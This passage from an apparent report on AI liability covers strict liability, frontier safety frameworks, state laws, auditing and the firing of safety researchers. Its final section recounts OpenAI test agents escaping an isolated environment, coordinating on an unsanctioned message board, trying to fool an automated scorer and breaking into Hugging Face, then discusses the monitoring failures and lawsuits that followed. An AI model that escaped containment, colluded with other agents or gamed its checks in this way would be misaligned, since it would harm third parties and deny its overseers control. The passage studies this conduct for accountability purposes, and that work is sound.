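| **High risk** | Pit bull: an AI system that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents without oversight |

New York City's chatbot told business owners that they could take part of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had written those answers, but the city had released the chatbot to the public and could correct it.

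The framework puts the triage assistant in the pit bull group, where the hospital could be liable when something goes wrong. This makes sense if the hospital knows what it has bought. But unlike a dog breeder, who does not normally alter the dog after selling it, the vendor can update the assistant every month. It may also know about a weakness it has not disclosed. The vendor and the hospital are therefore more like joint keepers of the dog.

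Wolves are the hardest case for a victim. Medieval communities killed them, which prevented further attacks but did not compensate anyone already harmed. Farrar compares wolves with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Those agents had escaped control but had an identifiable developer, so they were closer to a pit bull that had slipped its lead.

### Objections to strict liability

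Strict liability shifts the cost of harm to the vendor without increasing it. If the assistant's remaining errors cause $1 million of expected harm and 200 hospitals use it, the vendor can raise its price by $5,000 per hospital, so the cost no longer falls on a few unlucky patients. Companies often argue that strict liability would discourage innovation, but European Union legislators expected the new directive to encourage people to adopt AI by giving claimants the same protection whatever the technology. Nobody has tested that prediction, and the Commission's first evaluation of the directive is due by December 2030.

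A better version of the objection is that developers pay for all the harm but do not collect all the benefit. Suppose the assistant prevents $5 million of harm each year by finding urgent patients sooner, causes $1 million through its mistakes, and earns the vendor $500,000 in profit before damages. Full liability would turn that profit into a $500,000 loss and drive a useful product off the market unless hospitals paid more, which they might refuse to do because much of the benefit goes to patients. Public funding could cover the difference, but legislators would need to provide it when they changed the liability rule.

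The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot monitor how people use the model or recall a faulty version, and a volunteer who contributes to such a model could not afford to pay for its accidents. If the triage vendor had built its assistant on an exempt model, the vendor would be liable for the model's defects instead of the model's creators. This is a sensible compromise, because the vendor chose the model and earns money from it. But it leaves a victim with fewer companies to sue, and none under the directive if the person who caused the harm had downloaded the model and used it directly.

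Developers also say that users have more control over how a system is used. OpenAI made a version of this argument when it blamed Adam Raine's death on misuse. If a developer must pay whatever the user does, users may take less care, and developers may restrict useful features for everyone. The European rules partly address this. They count foreseeable misuse against the manufacturer but let courts reduce an award if the victim was careless. If a hospital cut its night staff because the vendor would pay for any mistakes, the patient could still sue the hospital for negligence, and national law may let the vendor recover part of its payment from the hospital.

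## What risk management do frontier developers promise, and do they carry it out?

A frontier safety framework is a developer's plan for testing its most capable models and deciding which safeguards they need. Its purpose is to prevent disasters too large for any court award to repair. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

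These plans would do little for the triage patient. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning a disaster that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or one that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. If a model led a triage assistant to miss one heart attack in 50, the harm would be far below that level, so OpenAI would have to deal with it under other policies. The plans still matter for accountability because they contain detailed safety promises, and some laws now make such promises enforceable.

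### From a risk to a decision

OpenAI's process has five main steps, which its rules on cyberattacks illustrate:

1. **Choose the risks.** OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.
2. **Set thresholds.** A model has "High" cyber capability if, for example, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
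3. **Test the model.** Engineers run automated tests on a version that rarely refuses requests, using the best available tools, to estimate what a determined attacker could achieve. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum, since someone may later find a way to get more out of the model.
4. **Add safeguards.** A High model needs them before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. Some guard against malicious users, for example by blocking dangerous requests. Others guard against the model itself, for example by restricting its internet access.
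5. **Decide.** An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. Under its framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

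OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. This weakens any defence that OpenAI never found Astra to be Critical. OpenAI could better argue that the new security requirements were the safeguards the framework called for. But it did not say in its announcement whether they met a Critical standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether it followed its rule or replaced a halt with something milder. To its credit, OpenAI announced the decision the next day, which is the only reason outsiders know about it.

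### Who can approve a release, and who can stop one?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follow a similar sequence, but the companies give the final decision to different people.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who approves?** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designee | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
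| **Who else can stop it?** | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in one situation | The board, which can reverse a decision | Not stated |
| **Can rivals' conduct affect the safeguards?** | Yes | Yes, under three conditions | Yes |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The policy does not explain what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. These two executives make the decisions, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose Anthropic's directors, normally learn of them afterwards. The board and the trust must both approve a decision in advance only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already impose similar risks.

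OpenAI's advisory group cannot delay a release, because the framework lets the company's leaders decide without the group. Those leaders also appoint the group's members for one-year terms. Giving one executive the final decision makes it clear whom to question afterwards, but that executive is also responsible for the company's revenue. The board can reverse a decision, but this power is useful only if directors hear about the problem in time.

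The governance section of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is three sentences long, and a commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it thin. The section doesn't name the body that makes decisions, so an outsider would not know whom to question. This is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, but in this case the company could fix it by naming that body.

### Promises that depend on rivals

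Anthropic promises less than it used to. In its first policy, it promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with plans for itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if the risk is not contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

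Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace of development and the world may be less safe. This may be true, but every developer can make the same argument, so all of them could go ahead with something that each considers too dangerous. The argument also resembles the defence that Learned Hand rejected in *The T.J. Hooper*, that a company need not take a precaution its competitors have not taken. Even if a pause would achieve nothing, a company that goes ahead is still responsible for what its own model does.

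OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but it must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's conditions are less strict because they let the company count weaker safeguards on other public models as a reason to accept the risk of its own.

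### Laws that enforce the promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than OpenAI's "severe harm". According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers must also update their frameworks every year, send regulators quarterly summaries and report certain safety incidents.

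The law largely lets each company decide what its framework contains. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law requires companies to disclose their plans but not to prove that they have carried them out.

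New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's model. New York's law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates a state office to oversee developers, which may make it easier to check whether they do what they promise. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules, finds that governments still disagree about key definitions and whom to cover.

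The AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and signing the EU's voluntary code of practice is one way to show compliance. A developer that breaches those duties risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's governance framework shows what the code involves in practice. The company keeps a report on the risks of each covered model and decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. If it finds it has not followed the framework, it must write a plan to correct this. Its Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance, so the European Commission knows which company to pursue.

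The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

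### Grading the frameworks

The broadest independent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents. Five companies also answered a questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, each grading the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the results. The table shows the scores for two of the six areas and the overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0.

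| Company | Safety framework | Governance and accountability | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | B | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | 2.01 |
| Meta | C− | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.33 |

The last two companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had published no framework. The experts complained that few of the thresholds in the published frameworks were numerical and that independent oversight was weak. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

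The overall scores call for some caution. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could manage its risks well and still reject that call. The framework grades do not depend on this indicator. The experts could also weigh the evidence as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot work out exactly why OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C.

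*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares 12 frameworks with 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It is easier to check because it includes the reasoning for all 780 judgements, so readers can see the passage that led to each one.

Both exercises mainly grade what companies have written or disclosed. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. A company that wrote an excellent framework and ignored it could therefore still get a good grade.

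### Did OpenAI break its own rule?

The clearest public test of whether a company followed its framework was OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required, and had therefore broken SB 53. OpenAI disputed the allegation, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

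OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

The disagreement is mostly about one row of a table in the framework. The column for required safeguards unconditionally lists protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the next column, which describes the risk. This favours the Midas Project's reading, but another table gives OpenAI's reading some support by listing a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy. Nobody had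 needed to settle the question before because cybersecurity is the only category that triggers these safeguards, as the 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted.

The two readings differ less than they seem to, because an appendix to the framework allows OpenAI to cite a model's lack of autonomy as one argument that it is safe from misalignment. OpenAI could have followed the stricter reading by making that argument, with evidence, in a formal safeguards report before using the model widely. Under its own reading, it only had to conclude that the rule did not apply.

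OpenAI's evidence is the weaker part of its case. The company said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led the world on tests of completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

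Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Applying the same principle to safety frameworks would make sense, because the company chooses the words and can change them before a release. Otherwise, companies can minimize their legal risk by keeping their frameworks vague.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, examine the choices California faces in implementing SB 53, including how detailed a framework must be. They describe the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims, and they argue that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. They defend the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later rules. That is reasonable, but the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests that the law will produce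 little evidence about compliance unless companies have to write promises that someone can check.

### Which promises are legally binding?

In May 2026, three months after the dispute, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. According to OpenAI (2026), the older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

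The new document repeats the definition of Critical cyber capability almost word for word, under the name "Tier 3", but omits the instruction to halt development and the disputed rule about misalignment. If OpenAI ignored either the instruction or the rule today, it could argue that it had not broken the framework it must follow by law. A prosecutor might answer that the new document describes the two frameworks as working together, or that OpenAI had misled the public about its practices. Anthropic also deals with SB 53 in a separate document.

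Companies have a fair reason for this separation, since they would set fewer ambitious goals if each one could lead to a $1 million penalty. But the public then needs to know which promises the state can enforce, and companies could help by marking those promises clearly.

### Boards, auditors and staff who object

Outsiders seldom see when a developer breaks a promise, so noticing it depends largely on people inside the company. The EU code assigns the jobs of owning, monitoring and checking risks to different people. In banks, an internal audit department usually reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews, and Google DeepMind assesses its own compliance at least once a year, but neither company's framework gives the reviewers this kind of independence.

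Anthropic has the most detailed rules for staff who suspect a violation. They can report it anonymously and choose who receives the report. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets a summary of all reports every quarter. Anthropic also promises not to suppress safety concerns with non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company. At least 200 employees see its full risk reports, so many people could notice if the public version were misleading. OpenAI has a policy for raising concerns, and its employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results.

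The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. It gave even these companies scores at or near zero for parts of the process, such as standards for investigations. Its expert reviewers also judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies, citing, for example, Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

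On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator of OpenAI's models. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

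The public evidence does not show who is right. A company must be able to protect secrets, including details that would help an attacker. But an evaluator can learn about problems only if staff can speak to it without fearing for their jobs, and even justified dismissals can make other employees cautious. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or appropriate people inside the company, but that list does not include private evaluators such as METR. Developers could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in writing with each evaluator what staff may tell it, and by letting someone independent of management investigate alleged breaches.

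### What could an outside auditor verify?

An auditor with full access to OpenAI's records could have resolved part of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute:

| Question | Could the auditor answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did OpenAI finish its tests before release? | Yes, from dated records |
| What did the Safety Advisory Group recommend? | Yes, from its written reasons |
| Did staff use the model widely before the safeguards were ready? | Yes, from access logs |
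| Did the framework require safeguards against misalignment? | Only after someone settles the wording |
| Could the model act alone for long periods? | Partly, because the tests are substitutes |
| Was the remaining risk acceptable? | No, because the framework sets no figure |

The first three questions are about procedure. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review that checks whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Like an ISO certificate, a clean result would show that the company has a working process, but not that a model is safe.

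Anthropic also plans outside reviews of its reasoning about risk. Reviewers would see its risk reports with almost nothing removed, could not have a financial interest in the company and would be free to publish their criticisms. This is a much stronger check. But Anthropic must complete a review only if the report covers a model that can match its research staff or greatly speed up AI progress, and only if the public version leaves out important information. The trust can demand a review at other times. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may come after Anthropic has made its decision.

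Bengio and colleagues warn that testing a model directly could miss dangerous capabilities before release, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. An auditor who repeats the developer's tests may get the same misleading result. Testing can also come too late, because a model can cause harm before public release if its developer uses it widely. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished some testing only after a period of broad internal use.

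Auditors also need to be independent. Some developers pay their outside testers, and companies disclose little about testers' freedom to publish. Companies pay their auditors in accounting too, but the law sets standards for that work. The pool of experts is also small. One *Trust but Verify* author has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. None of these moves suggests misconduct, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient.

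The companies in the White House accord must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. Until those standards exist, an auditor can do little more than check whether each company has kept its own promises. At Google DeepMind, the auditor would first have to find out which "appropriate governance function" was supposed to approve the model.

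## Who has answered for the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI had trained the models, chosen the test and run it, so it was the developer, deployer and user at once. Most of the disputes between companies that complicate the triage case therefore don't arise here. But different people at OpenAI knew different parts of what was going wrong, so it is hard to say who should have stopped it.

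The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, also took part. The agents gained access to dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied private code, and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data.

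### What OpenAI's staff knew

The fullest account comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August. These are the main dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
| 27 June | After an alert, on-call staff trace similar activity to an ExploitGym test and advise that stopping it is not required |
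| 5 July | After an outage, staff open a security incident and find that agents have taken control of an internal service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after fixing the weaknesses it has found |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
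| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Yet on-call staff had identified a message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen one in May. The company had the information it needed before it restarted the tests, but perhaps no one with the power to keep the tests stopped had all of it.

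OpenAI has been slightly inconsistent about how serious this failure was. It wrote in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it wrote that they "could have" done so. The summary's wording would be more useful to a claimant, because "should" comes much closer to admitting fault.

### Who noticed first?

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own security team had discovered the activity. But according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after somebody had notified the FBI. The Decoder also reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

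The August report reconciles most of this. OpenAI's monitoring did raise the alert on 19 July, but the alert concerned a later attack by agents on OpenAI's internal systems. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already discovered the attack on its systems itself and had replaced two of the credentials while responding to it.

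The Record, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the intrusion without Hugging Face's analysis. OpenAI probably would have, because the agents had left the credentials behind, but it might have taken longer.

### Who had which duty?

OpenAI's August account does not blame individual employees. Its findings nevertheless suggest who had which duty:

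| Who | Duty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Test designers | Set suitable tasks and watch the agents | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running |
| Staff who saw early signs | Tell people who could act | The leaders of the 5 July response did not learn what the signs meant |
| Security team | Contain the agents and find out what they were doing | It repaired the weaknesses it found, but agents got out again within about a day of the restart |
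| Management | Decide who can stop a test and who must approve a restart | OpenAI promised clearer rules after the intrusion |
| Hugging Face | Protect its systems and its users' data | It had undiscovered flaws, but it detected, contained and disclosed the intrusion |

The impossible tasks mattered because the agents rarely gave up. About 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, so a designer could have given the agents a safe way to stop. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

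OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is probably true, but an alert is useful only if somebody acts on it, and staff had let the test continue after receiving one on 27 June.

Those on-call staff may deserve some of the blame, but they could also end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. If the old rules were unclear on these points, much of the responsibility belongs to the managers who left them that way. This would also be what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a gap in active responsibility, because people who could have prevented the harm may not have known that it was their job.

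The most useful change is that OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the test would continue unless somebody had a reason to stop it.

Unknown flaws in a supplier's software let the agents out, and some Hugging Face users had left their credentials in public. By the causal test of Porter and colleagues, all of these were probably causes. But Hugging Face doesn't deserve much blame on that basis, since it had not agreed to OpenAI's test and could hardly prepare for hundreds of cooperating agents.

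*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the cybersecurity research firm IANS, also focuses on missed warnings and weak governance. The firm's experts thought OpenAI had not settled which controls and governance structures the whole industry should adopt.

### The outside review

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. They worked at OpenAI for six days and published their findings on the same day as the company. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), analyses more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. This was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe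 as often unreliable.

The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these took part in the attack. Many joined after reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. OpenAI had first said in July that the agents wanted the test's solutions. The reviewers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, although the scorer did not contain the check they were trying to get around.

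The review is much less informative about staff decisions. Its scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process, the company's planned repairs and the events in May. The reviewers therefore did not judge whether staff should have stopped the test on 27 June or kept it stopped after 5 July. The public still depends on OpenAI's criticism of itself to assess those decisions.

The reviewers took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers affected some choices in drafting and editing. Their candour counts in their favour, but a reviewer who needs an invitation cannot easily ask a chief executive why the tests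 restarted. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB examined Uber's staffing and supervision as well as its software. METR has itself called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder.

### Two lawsuits

On 29 September 2026, a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California state court. It seeks to hold the company liable for the attack and alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

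California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office had announced an investigation in September, sued on 16 November. He called the intrusion "entirely foreseeable", as Lecher (2026), in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, reported. The details of the complaint come from Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. None of its allegations has been through a trial:

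- OpenAI tested dangerous models in an environment it knew to be flawed, and ignored signs that agents had escaped.
- It told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- It then refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.
- It misled the public about how well it controlled its models.

The figure of 80 counts losses of control, which may have ranged from trivial to serious, and does not mean that agents broke into 80 companies.

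One of the state's two legal theories relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Private claimants must have lost money or property to sue under it, but the attorney general can sue without showing a loss. This matters because Hugging Face, the most obvious victim, has been cooperating with OpenAI and has not announced a suit of its own.

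The other theory is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health or safety. A factory that pollutes a town's air is one example. The way a company does business can also qualify. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous. But the July intrusion mainly harmed one company, so Bonta will have to show that OpenAI's testing endangers a much larger group of people.

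The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, and the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000. In some consumer cases, California courts have instead counted each person a company misled. With a million misled people, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The deception claim could therefore cost OpenAI far more than the intrusion claim.

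A court order could matter more than either sum. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An order could, for example, make OpenAI's promise to pause after a severe alert enforceable in court. News reports had described no later filing or ruling in the state's case by early December.

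### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general, which the state disputes.

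There is good evidence that OpenAI is not the only developer with this problem. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that Anthropic has also reported breaches by its models. OpenAI has disclosed separate cases in which its models exceeded their intended limits during tests by two outside partners.

This argument is a weak defence to a claim of carelessness, though. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar one in *The T.J. Hooper*. If every laboratory knew that agents could escape from tests, it is also harder for OpenAI to claim that it could not have foreseen the danger. The argument works better as a complaint about fairness and as a reason for legislators to set rules for all developers.

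OpenAI's disclosures deserve more credit, since much of the evidence against the company comes from its own August report. If a court ignored this when punishing OpenAI, other developers would have a reason to publish less. But disclosure and repair cannot show that OpenAI took enough care in June. OpenAI has explained its conduct, but Bovens's definition of accountability also requires a forum that can question the company. If the state's allegation that OpenAI withheld information is true, the company has been least forthcoming with the body best able to question it.

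### Would a negligence claim succeed?

The state does not have to prove ordinary negligence for its claims, but a company harmed by the agents might have to. A court could probably find that OpenAI owed a duty of care to companies its agents might reach, as in van der Merwe and colleagues' example of the escaped computer worm.

OpenAI calls the episode "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It had tested the isolated environment, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. Earlier signs of trouble weaken this defence, because a claimant need only show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. OpenAI was testing models' ability to hack, with safeguards removed, and staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission. By 5 July they also knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. In May, other agents had used exposed credentials to act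 on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, and it is not clear that anyone at the company knew about the May incident at the time.

OpenAI had a reason to remove the safeguards that make a model refuse to hack, since leaving them on would have spoiled the test. That reason does not apply to monitors that only watch. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents.

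OpenAI could also have paused for longer after 5 July. Suppose a longer pause would have cost $3 million and cut the chance of an intrusion by 20 percentage points. Under the Learned Hand test, not pausing for longer was negligent if an intrusion could be expected to cause more than $15 million of harm ($3 million divided by 0.2). If monitoring would have cost $200,000 and reduced the risk by the same amount, the threshold would be $1 million. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the lack of monitoring is likely to be harder to defend than the decision not to pause for longer.

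A claimant could prove causation more easily by arguing that OpenAI should have kept its tests paused than by relying on the monitors. All the agents in the July intrusion came from tests that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards, so the intrusion would not have happened as it did if the tests had stayed off. If the claim relied on the monitors, the claimant would also have to prove that someone would have acted on the alert.

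OpenAI's later repairs may not help the claimant much. American courts generally do not accept repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise put off making them. Evidence of what OpenAI knew and could have done before the intrusion is still admissible.

Damage may be the weakest part of the claim. Hugging Face probably had to pay for investigating the intrusion, replacing credentials and rebuilding systems, but courts often dismiss negligence claims for purely financial loss. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has asked OpenAI to release the agents' records to researchers and to commit $100 million worth of computing power, as The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported. The computing power would help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences, so the figure does not measure the company's losses. A court might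 also reduce any award if Hugging Face had been careless about its own security.

### No product and no intent

Product liability fits this case poorly because OpenAI had not sold Hugging Face anything. The research model was an internal prototype. Customers could buy GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the version involved in the intrusion, which had reduced safeguards. Even if a court called the models products, the European directive would not help Hugging Face, since companies cannot claim under it.

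The intrusion looks like hacking, but there may be no person who committed a crime. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires a person to have accessed a computer intentionally and without permission. The agents are not legal persons, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to enter Hugging Face. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, sees a similar difficulty in Britain's 1990 hacking law. The agents' actions would probably fall within it if a person had carried them out, but the law is less clear if the fault was carelessness in designing or containing the system. The firm asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause serious harm should become an offence.

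Such an offence would be better based on recklessness, which means ignoring a known risk, than on negligence, which could send a researcher to prison for one bad decision on a night shift. But recklessness might be hard to prove here. The on-call staff knew about the message board in June but did not think it required them to stop the test. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response did not know what the earlier signs meant.

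A prosecutor could try to combine what OpenAI's employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together employees' knowledge when deciding what the bank had known. Other courts have been reluctant to go that far. If a court combined employees' knowledge under a new recklessness offence, OpenAI could be guilty even if none of its employees was.

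## How do outsiders learn that an AI system has failed, and why?

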